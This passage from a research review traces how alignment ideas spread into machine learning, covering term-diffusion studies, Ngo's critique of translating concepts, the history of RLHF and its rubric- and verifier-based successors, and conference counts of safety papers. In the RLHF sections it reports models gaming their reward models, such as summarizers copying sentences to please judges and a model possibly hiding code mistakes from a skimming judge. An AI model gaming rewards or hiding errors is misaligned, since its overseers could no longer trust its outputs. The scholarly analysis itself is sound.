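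Some differences in style also affect the measure of breadth. Berkes and Gaetani asked ChatGPT to rewrite an influential 1996 abstract on immunity in fruit flies in plainer language, which raised its share of common words from 77.9 to 92.7 per cent. The content was the same, but the new version was at a distance of 0.196 from the original, compared with 0.334 for a different paper from the same narrow area. A plain abstract could therefore seem far from its adopters partly because they write differently. The researchers' main tests subtract the distance to random papers, which should remove some of this error.

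It is hard to say how far these results apply to alignment. Immunologists and pharmacologists share a good deal of training and agree on what a protein is. A theorist who studies corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, may have less in common with an engineer who trains image classifiers. If the model is right, language should matter more between communities this far apart. But the model assumes that better wording can bridge the gap, which may not be true when two communities disagree about which concepts make sense.

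### Which new terms spread widely

Familiar words make an idea easier to understand, but readers can also learn what a term means from the established terms that regularly appear with it. Cheng and colleagues studied this in the titles and abstracts of 38 million articles from all fields of science. They followed 56,540 terms that first appeared between 1993 and 2016, and used each term's circumstances in a given year to predict how many articles would use it the next year.

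The table gives the predicted change in the number of articles when each condition is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

| Condition | Change in articles the next year |
|---|---|
| The term keeps the same company from year to year | +53% |
| The accompanying terms are close to one another in meaning | +25% |
| The accompanying terms are prominent | +15% |
| The authors who use the term are prominent | +5% |
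| The same authors keep using the term | +2% |
| The authors who use the term have worked with one another | −15% |

The intellectual conditions predicted a term's spread better than the social ones. A term spread most when researchers used it consistently, within a recognisable topic and alongside well-known ideas. The main social condition was that its users came from groups that had not worked together.

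However, success may produce some of these conditions. A term that appears in a thousand articles a year will appear alongside much the same terms each year simply because there are so many articles, while a term that appears in three may not. Similarly, when there is only one paper on an idea, everyone writing about it has worked together, and this becomes less true as more people join. Cheng and colleagues controlled for a term's age but not for how many articles already used it, so 53 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the effect of consistent usage.

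They also found that abstract readability was associated with about 9 per cent more articles. They based this measure on the Dale-Chall formula, in which a high score normally means a text is hard to read, so it would be unwise to rely on the direction of this small effect.

All the main conditions mattered more as a term aged. In a term's first seven years, an increase of one standard deviation in consistency added one to three articles a year, but by years 21 to 23 it added about 15. Having users from separate groups made a difference of about one article a year at first and more than 15 later. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because the same percentage effect amounts to more articles once a term is common. Cheng and colleagues think a new term also needs time to acquire a settled meaning before other communities can make much use of it.

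If they are right, alignment researchers could help their ideas spread by using each term consistently, even if their prose became no plainer. They would also need people other than their existing co-authors to use those terms.

### Translation, shared vocabulary and separate development

Researchers whose fields use different conceptual frameworks can translate an idea into the other field's terms. They can also agree on a small shared vocabulary for joint work and otherwise keep their own frameworks. The historian of science Peter Galison called places where scientists work together this way trading zones, because people can trade without sharing a language or worldview. A third option is for researchers to develop their own framework separately until it describes the subject so well that others switch to it.

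Biologists built a shared vocabulary of this kind with gene ontology, one of the terms that Cheng and colleagues followed. Researchers who studied different species used to have separate vocabularies for what genes do, which made it hard to compare a gene in yeast with one in mice. In 1998 a group of them began building a common one, starting with yeast, fruit flies and mice. The first article appeared in 1999 with 11 authors, and in 2016 the term appeared in 907 articles by 6,154 authors. Specialists in yeast and mice could keep their own ways of thinking as long as they labeled genes in the same way.

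Alignment researchers have mostly tried translating their ideas into the terms of machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the most encouraging example, because it belongs to the line of work that led to RLHF. This is evidence that a translated idea can reach ordinary practice, but weaker evidence that translation was the reason, since the later work also supplied a method that solved a problem machine learning researchers already had.

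Goal misgeneralization is a more disputed translation. Alignment researchers had long worried about inner misalignment, in which training produces a system whose goals differ from the one its developers rewarded. Machine-learning researchers usually call a trained model's behavior on new inputs "generalization". The translated term describes the worry as a system learning a goal that works in training but generalizes wrongly.

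Suppose developers reward a robot for fetching cups, and every cup in training is red. The robot could have learned to fetch cups or to fetch red things, and would earn the same reward either way. When it later passes over a blue cup and brings back a red book, its developers say its goal has misgeneralized. Ngo objects that the term assumes there was a correct generalization. He thinks the real difficulty is that "correct generalization" isn't well defined. The training examples fit both goals equally well, so the only reason to favour cups is that the developers intended them.

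Ngo is complaining about more than dilution in Berkes and Gaetani's sense. He thinks the translation replaced the original problem with a different one and confused alignment researchers as well as outsiders. An engineer might answer that the term is clear enough to design an experiment around, since the developers knew they wanted cups. That seems right for cups, but it is less convincing for a goal such as "act in people's interests", which the developers themselves could not spell out.

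OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization was another attempt at translation. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it can outperform the weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A commenter on Ngo's post, leogao, had the impression that the project was explicitly meant to frame alignment in machine learning's terms so that machine learning researchers could contribute, and thought that this had, somewhat predictably, not worked out. Ngo thinks the machine-learning framing made the research unpromising from the start.

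Neither of them says how he would measure the result. One could count how many people from outside alignment took up weak-to-strong generalization, but that would not settle Ngo's objection, because he thinks the experiments missed the problem, and having more people run them would not change that.

Ngo is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", a term associated with the researcher Owain Evans for a model's use of facts from its training that are not in the prompt. He accepts that putting the idea in machine-learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others do interesting experiments. Researchers can test whether a model uses a fact without first agreeing on what it would mean for the model to have goals, as they would need to for inner misalignment.

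### Ngo's case against translation

Ngo uses these examples to argue more broadly that alignment researchers should have paid less attention to machine learning's framework. He thinks that he and others, including the funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), made a significant mistake by pushing researchers to engage with it.

He starts by claiming that the two frameworks were fundamentally different. Ideas such as corrigibility and situational awareness did not fit naturally into a framework where a system's goal was its reward function. His examples make this plausible for the 2010s, when most machine learning systems could not hold a conversation, let alone detect that someone was testing them.

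Ngo then argues that translation was slow and seldom worth the effort before there was striking evidence. Machine learning researchers raised objections that seemed extremely nitpicky to people in alignment. Even those who accepted a concept in principle rarely worked out what it implied for their other beliefs. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of communicating across frameworks. He also blames motivated reasoning and the effect some conclusions would have had on people's careers and identities.

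This weakens the argument as evidence that people reject ideas because they don't understand them. Someone who rejects an idea because it threatens their career may understand it very well, so a better translation or framework wouldn't help much. Objections that feel nitpicky can also be correct. Ngo grants that mainstream researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to connect their work with the existing literature, and some of the objections he found tiresome may have done this.

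His next premise is that translation wasted the translators' time and sometimes muddled their ideas. Besides goal misgeneralization, his examples are *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that he considers not very useful compared with the institute's other research, and his own paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. His paper mainly aimed to make alignment concepts intelligible to machine learning researchers, and he now values it much less than he did. His willingness to criticise his own work makes him more credible, but these are one researcher's judgements of a few papers, and out-of-context reasoning is evidence against his premise.

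Finally, Ngo argues that alignment's concepts won anyway because they described large language models better. Machine learning researchers now talk about instructions and situational awareness. He complains that they have squeezed these ideas into their old framework without noticing the confusion, and that most could not clearly explain why a model follows instructions.

If this history is right, the models changed people's minds more than anyone's writing did. That is a good reason to expect less from translation, but it does not show that separate development works better. Even by Ngo's account, alignment's framework has not replaced machine learning's. Machine learning researchers took some of its terms and kept the rest of their own concepts, so the result looks more like a shared vocabulary. Two researchers can both measure whether a model can detect that it is being tested while disagreeing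 about what awareness is. Ngo regards this as confusion, but a shared term may be all they need for that experiment.

Ngo concludes that alignment researchers should have treated their concepts as "butterfly ideas", which are too delicate to handle early. He thinks real progress comes from building a different framework until it can replace the dominant one. Cheng and colleagues' results give his view a little support, since ideas gained few extra articles from reaching separate groups in their early years. But the researchers found no sign that early contact did harm.

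Delicate ideas are also hard to tell from bad ones. Ngo's examples are concepts that later turned out to describe language models, but other concepts from the same community may have deserved the reception they got. One commenter who is trying to build a new framework said they could not tell whether the attempt was succeeding, and doubted that anyone else could. Another wanted to apply embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, to alignment. People with the technical skill to use these ideas found them foreign, and those who understood them lacked the technical training. The commenter said that having no realistic way to reach an audience had halted projects.

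Ngo also applies this argument to the alignment community. He thinks many of its current concepts, including "scheming" (an AI system secretly working towards its own goals), are too vague or confused to support clear thinking. He believes the most original ideas now come from people outside the best-funded groups, such as those who explain a model's behaviour by the personas it adopts.

Commenters disagreed with Ngo most about this part. The commenter leogao thought the work on personas looked like stories that no evidence could refute, and found it less useful than ordinary safety research at the AI companies. Another comment suggested that the same work may have helped to guide Evans's research, including on emergent misalignment. A third disputed Ngo's claim that people treat scheming as a yes-or-no matter, and argued that researchers can use a working concept before they have settled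 what "alignment" means. This comment also described Anthropic's recent research on personas as largely an attempt to make the idea clear to sceptical laboratories, which would mean that people who favour one of Ngo's preferred frameworks have already started to translate it.

### What machine learning researchers liked reading

Both sides of this dispute rely mostly on memory and impressions. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) reports a small pilot study of how outsiders respond to writing about AI safety. Vael Gates and Collin Burns chose authors at random from the 2021 programmes of three large machine-learning conferences, and about 28 took part. Each participant read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

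Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one ranking. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first. Gates's own talk about interviews with AI researchers and an essay by Sam Bowman on why language researchers should engage with safety came next. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last, although both were popular in the effective altruism community, to which many safety researchers belong.

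The participants preferred technical material written for a machine learning audience, usually by machine learning researchers. They often complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions and more lists of problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately, which is the opposite of Ngo's advice.

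The comparison can't show that translation caused the higher ratings, because the texts made different claims. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and never explicitly say that AI could threaten human survival, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI could be very dangerous. One commenter on the study guessed that a typical reader of Steinhardt would carry on exactly as before, while a viewer of Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment research exists. The study did not ask whether any of the material changed participants' minds.

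Reputation may also have affected the ratings, because participants knew who had written each piece, and the same claim can sound insightful from a well-known researcher but speculative from a stranger. Everyone was assigned the same order, so earlier pieces may have influenced how participants rated later ones. The exact ranking is also uncertain. A commenter compared how much people liked the top two and found average scores of 5.7 and 5.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

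The most important limitation for the comprehension account is that nobody tested what the participants had understood. Some may have understood Carlsmith's argument perfectly and thought it was wrong, since "speculative" is not a natural complaint about a text one can't follow. Another commenter criticised the study for seeming to assume that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work.

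An experiment could test whether the vocabulary keeps readers from understanding an idea or whether they understand it but aren't convinced. Researchers would write the same argument in alignment terms and in machine-learning terms, remove the authors' names and randomly give each participant one version. They would then ask participants to apply the idea to a new case, and ask separately whether they believed it. If readers of the machine-learning version applied the idea better, the alignment vocabulary had made it harder to understand. If both groups applied it equally well but didn't believe it, the authors would need better evidence or a better argument rather than further translation.

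## Why useful techniques spread without their original purpose

A machine learning researcher who finds the arguments in an alignment paper unconvincing may still use its method. On this account, researchers adopt techniques that help with problems they already have, and the inventor's reasons make little difference. A technique can therefore spread through a whole field without its new users coming to share the concern that motivated it.

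### Relative advantage and altered ideas

The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the study of how innovations spread in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He used the term "relative advantage" for how much better an innovation seems to potential adopters than what they use now. This advantage depends on the adopter's problem, so a method that halves the cost of labelling data offers nothing to a researcher who needs no labels.

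This account can easily become circular. If we call a technique useful because people adopted it, useful techniques spread by definition. To test the account, we have to find out what a technique offered people before most of them adopted it. The account would at least explain why computer science professors took up deep learning without waiting for their departments to hire a specialist.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that people change an idea as they take it up for their own ends, rather than passing it from group to group in finished form. He called this translation, though he meant something broader than rewriting alignment ideas in machine-learning terms. Lockridge and Van Ittersum, in *Bruno Latour's illustration of translation*, summarise a diagram of the process from his 1999 book. Someone whose goal is blocked takes up a tool that comes with its own goal, and ends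 up with a third goal somewhat different from both. In Latour's example, an angry person who only wanted to hurt somebody picks up a gun and now wants to kill.

Rogers's concept helps to predict who will adopt a technique. Latour claims that the technique and what people want from it both change as they use it. RLHF is a good case for checking both ideas, because its inventors stated their purpose and later users have described what they did with the method.

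### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. The part of the system that chooses what to do is called the policy. Somebody normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for a video game with points but hard for cleaning a table. People could score the system's behaviour themselves, but the system may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score.

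In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) got around this by training a second neural network to predict what people would prefer. They let the policy act in a game or simulation, then showed a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them.

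The second network, the reward model, then learned from these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the reward model gives the first clip a total reward of 2 and the second a total of 1, it assigns a 73 per cent probability to the person choosing the first. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the model to give that choice a higher probability. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

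Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. The three processes ran at the same time, so people kept judging the policy's latest behaviour. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy sometimes exploited gaps in what the reward model had learned. In the tennis-like game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

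With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. The results on Atari games were mixed. The method beat conventional reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. It could also teach behaviour that nobody had a formula for. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

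Others had already trained systems on human preferences, and Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make this approach affordable for much harder tasks. People judged less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour. For the Atari games, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

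Anyone could check this relative advantage, and it answered a practical objection. In his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to overcome this objection so that people would work on the deeper problems with the approach. The 2017 paper cites worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

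Other researchers could use the method without sharing those worries. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) noted that the approach "drastically reduces human effort". *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, described the 2017 method simply as a way to bring human preferences into deep reinforcement learning.

### From summaries to ChatGPT

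Christiano also wanted to apply the method to language models, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around that time, started a larger team in 2018 to work on it.

The team's first paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), came out a year later. The team used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, and asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage in a given style, such as cheerful. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

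A language model can also learn to write nonsense that happens to get a high score from the reward model. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the new model and the original model give to a piece of text. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a text that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.46 points, so training moves the new model away from ordinary language only when the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

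Training models to summarize was harder. After 60,000 human judgements, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". People preferred the results to human-written summaries, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some of the judges seem to have checked for copying as a shortcut to judging accuracy, and the models learned to satisfy them by copying.

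Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again with larger models and better-trained judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They gave the judges detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43 per cent of the time.

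Anyone who built summarisers could see the appeal of better results from a much smaller model. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, and researchers already knew that it matched human judgement poorly. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but with length held constant, people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. The method was expensive, since the judges worked for thousands of hours.

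Christiano, who had taken over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, thought the result looked ready for use in products. Some of his colleagues began this work, which Ryan Lowe came to lead, and produced InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Customers want answers to their questions, but a plain language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind.

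*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) traces the standard three-stage form of RLHF to the 2022 paper on this work. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers, then improve it with human comparisons, as in the earlier work. Late in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* quotes an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Its popularity gave other companies a commercial reason to copy whatever had made ChatGPT work.

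A large measured advantage doesn't seem to have been enough to make other laboratories adopt RLHF quickly. OpenAI published evidence in 2020 that the method produced much better summaries of Reddit posts. Yet Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that before ChatGPT no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF, except Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. If he is right, strong public evidence did not persuade the others, and Anthropic's use of the method looks like spread through personal contact. But few companies urgently needed better summaries of Reddit posts. They wanted a chatbot that the public would use, and nobody had shown them that RLHF could help produce one before late 2022.

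### What has replaced human feedback by 2026

Developers have since removed people from much of the process. *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the dominant method for training models to reason. A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or runs tests on the model's code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the RLHF objective with a different source of reward. Only correct answers earn a reward, so nobody has to compare outputs.

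No program can check whether advice is wise or an essay is interesting. *RubricHub* (2026) explains that researchers have turned to rubrics for such open-ended tasks. A rubric lists the qualities a good answer should have, a language model judges the answer on each one, and the developers combine the results into a single reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this makes training depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

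| Method | What produces the reward | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A model trained on people's comparisons | Tasks where people can recognise a good answer |
| Verifiable rewards | A program that checks the result | Mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers |
| Rubrics | A language model that applies written criteria | Explanations, teaching, safety and answers that deserve partial credit |

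The Chinese company DeepSeek says in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that conventional RLHF needs extensive human annotation and that the company no longer uses reward models of that kind. On tasks that are hard to check, the model judges answers against rubrics, and training improves its judging along with its answering. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small, varied set of human judgements, though this is the company's own assessment.

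Human preferences are still useful in training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models based on them apply to almost any task, but need preference data and can be hard to interpret. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, still has an RLHF stage but collects no new human labels for it. It takes its rewards from a freely available reward model and its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, but doesn't use the preferences themselves in training.

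The history fits Latour's claim well. Developers kept the parts that helped them, mainly a reward and an algorithm that trains a model to earn it, and replaced the human judges wherever a cheaper substitute worked. Christiano had expected some of this, and he and his colleagues had discussed a time when models could predict human judgements well enough that nobody would need to collect new ones. But he wanted human judgement to guide the system even if people gave it less often, and a program that checks sums doesn't use human judgement at all.

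### The worry about supervision

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two outputs is better, but alignment researchers worry about systems more capable than the people supervising them. If a model writes a program of 100,000 lines and the judge can only skim it, the judge will reward code that looks right, and a model trained on those judgements may learn to hide its mistakes. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of criticisms on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the method rewards whatever the judge finds most convincing, even when it is false.

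Stiennon and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem. As they trained models harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The researchers could discover this because people can judge summaries. If nobody had been able to judge the outputs, they would have seen only the improving scores.

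*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) says that long-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated the work, and it expresses particular interest in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. Readers outside alignment seem to have noticed its other motive, which was to improve summaries. One of the paper's published NeurIPS reviews says the work was motivated by the failure of standard training and word-overlap scores to capture human satisfaction. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) also presents the method as a way to improve summaries.

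Neither description is wrong, because the paper opens with the same complaint about training and metrics. The paper gives two reasons for the work, and these readers repeated the one that concerned their own field. They may have known about the other and thought it irrelevant to a review or a survey. These few short descriptions show that people could understand, assess and recommend the method without mentioning the concern about supervision, though they can't show that the concern failed to spread.

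Verifiable rewards let developers avoid the problem for some tasks, since a program can confirm an answer that its users could not have worked out. The problem returns with rubrics, because somebody has to know whether the judging model is right. Developers who worry about the quality of their automatic judges therefore face part of the problem that worried Christiano, but they came to it through their own work.

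### The dispute over whether RLHF helped

Adoption this wide would be an outstanding success for most research, but some alignment researchers think it did harm. Christiano wrote his 2023 post to answer them.

He argues that somebody had to make the simple method work before anyone could try the more ambitious ones. Debate, for example, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also requires a system to learn from expensive human judgements. He adds that it is hard to interest people in the flaws of a method nobody has built. If so, spreading a technique could indirectly help its original purpose, because users who run into its limits have a reason to work on them.

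Christiano himself gave the best reply to this argument. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked instead on something better suited to small models.

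Critics also say that RLHF mainly made products better, and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn $10 billion of additional investment into AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly for other reasons. It was easy to use, it was built for conversation, and the public had not realised how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training a model to imitate good dialogues. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone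 had argued strongly that RLHF would speed up commercialisation.

One could try to settle this by comparing two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which was not. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, while another commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than text-davinci-002. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-002 also benefited from human feedback by learning to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models.

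Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he thought behaved too badly to be a viable product. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. One participant suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. This could explain why people disagreed about how much RLHF helps, since a researcher who compares typical answers would see a small advantage, while a company that fears embarrassment would see a large one.

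The two men's views ended up closer than they began. Habryka had in mind total AI investment of $200–500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards building such systems. By Habryka's division of the credit for ChatGPT, RLHF would account for at least four to eight of those weeks. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

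Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or differently, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. This answers the argument as stated, but he must also show that developing RLHF early had some benefit, and his misjudgement about debate makes that harder.

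No one can observe a world without RLHF, so the size of its effect will probably stay uncertain. RLHF looks less successful as an alignment project than its popularity suggests. Christiano meant it as a first step, but most of those who adopted it had good reasons to use it even if no one ever took the next step.

### Which alignment ideas should spread

On this account, an alignment idea will spread when it solves a problem that other researchers already have. They will probably be quick to adopt a way to catch a coding assistant hiding its mistakes, even if some of them think talk of AI catastrophe is silly. Few will probably adopt a theory of how to keep a far more capable system willing to accept correction, however clearly it is explained, because hardly anyone outside alignment needs it yet.

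Adopters are also likely to drop whatever they don't need, as developers did with the human judges. They have reason to leave out a safeguard that only slows training, but users of RLHF kept a penalty for straying from the original model because without it they got nonsense. An alignment researcher who wants a safeguard to survive should therefore try to make the technique depend on it.

As AI systems take on longer tasks, more users will receive work that they can't check, and supervising AI will become an ordinary commercial problem. The methods alignment researchers have developed for this could then spread quickly, even if the wider concern that motivated them does not. This may still be too late for problems that have to be solved before anybody runs into them.

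Relying on usefulness also has a drawback, which follows from Habryka's argument. The alignment ideas that spread most easily this way are the ones that improve products, so they are also the most likely to speed up AI development. Ideas with no immediate use avoid that side effect, but they need another way to spread, such as teachers who pass them on or funders who will pay people to work on them before there is any demand.

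## How far alignment research reaches other researchers

RLHF is widely used, but that does not show how far the rest of alignment research has spread. To measure this, researchers have surveyed AI experts about alignment concepts, counted alignment papers at large conferences and mapped who writes papers with whom. Surveys measure whether people have heard of an idea, which is the weakest stage of adoption. Paper counts and co-authorship data come closer to measuring use, but they don't show why researchers took up the subject.

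### What AI experts have heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew four concepts from alignment research: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight, and coherent extrapolated volition. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

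Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

For comparison, Field asked about several ideas from ordinary machine learning, including empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data) and Markov random fields (which represent how variables depend on one another). The table gives, for each concept, the share of respondents who had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

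| Concept | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| The alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |

The survey's detailed results show that 21 per cent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and some of the others knew a little about it or had at least heard the name. The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, which is too low. The experts also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning, so it isn't surprising that many didn't know a specialised term from a smaller field.

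Asking whether people know a term can also underestimate how many know the idea. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea it names. Many respondents also shared some of the alignment field's purpose, with 77 per cent agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

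The survey's response rate was about 10 per cent, so these figures could be too high or too low. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, or sceptics may have been keen to object. The subject has also become much more common at conferences since the survey appeared in February 2025.

Field found that people who knew alignment concepts tended to worry more, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated (r = −0.23). People who are already worried also have more reason to read about alignment, and the sample included safety researchers, who tend to be both worried and familiar with the concepts.

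Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, chosen at random. Three were about the dangers of technology, including an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' views changed little whichever text they read, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it does not support the idea that a short introduction is enough to make sceptics concerned.

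### Safety papers at the main conferences

The number of safety papers has grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, four in machine learning, three in natural language processing, and three in ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers by subject and labeled that subject as either a main aim of the paper or a side note, and Silva and Oduro dropped the side notes.

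A paper counted as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Work on making narrower models robust or explaining their decisions went into a separate class. By this definition, the conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total. The figure was 160 (1.5 per cent) in 2023, 580 (4.0 per cent) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, when safety overtook AI ethics.

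The exact numbers depend on how the language model sorted the papers. When Silva and Oduro repeated the sorting with a second model, the results almost always matched on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all. The results matched less often, 85 per cent of the time, on whether that subject was a main aim, and chance alone would produce much of that agreement. But the count rises just as steeply without this second step, so the growth itself is not in much doubt.

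The machine learning and language conferences published 97.1 per cent of the safety papers in the sample, but they also published about 97.5 per cent of all the papers, so safety papers were no more likely than average to appear at these mainstream conferences. The sample excludes forum posts and preprints that never reached a conference. Reviewers at these conferences now accept many more safety papers than they used to, even as a share of everything they accept, which is a better sign that safety research is reaching other researchers.

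Most of this research is on a few topics. Interpretability accounts for 35 per cent of the safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19 per cent, and alignment training, including methods like RLHF, for 18 per cent. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about AI control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Most of the common topics at the conferences also help people build or sell AI products, as we would expect if researchers adopt what is useful to them.

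Other counts define safety research differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025. It classes 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent) and 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20 per cent) as research on "safety and reliability". These shares are higher partly because the totals exclude machine learning research unrelated to generative AI. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that defines safety broadly, also reports growth since 2016, but much of the literature it covers is about robustness and safe reinforcement learning.

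These counts don't show who wrote the papers. A vision researcher who switches to interpretability and a graduate of an alignment training programme each add one paper to the total, but only the vision researcher's paper is evidence that the subject has reached someone from another field.

### Who writes papers together

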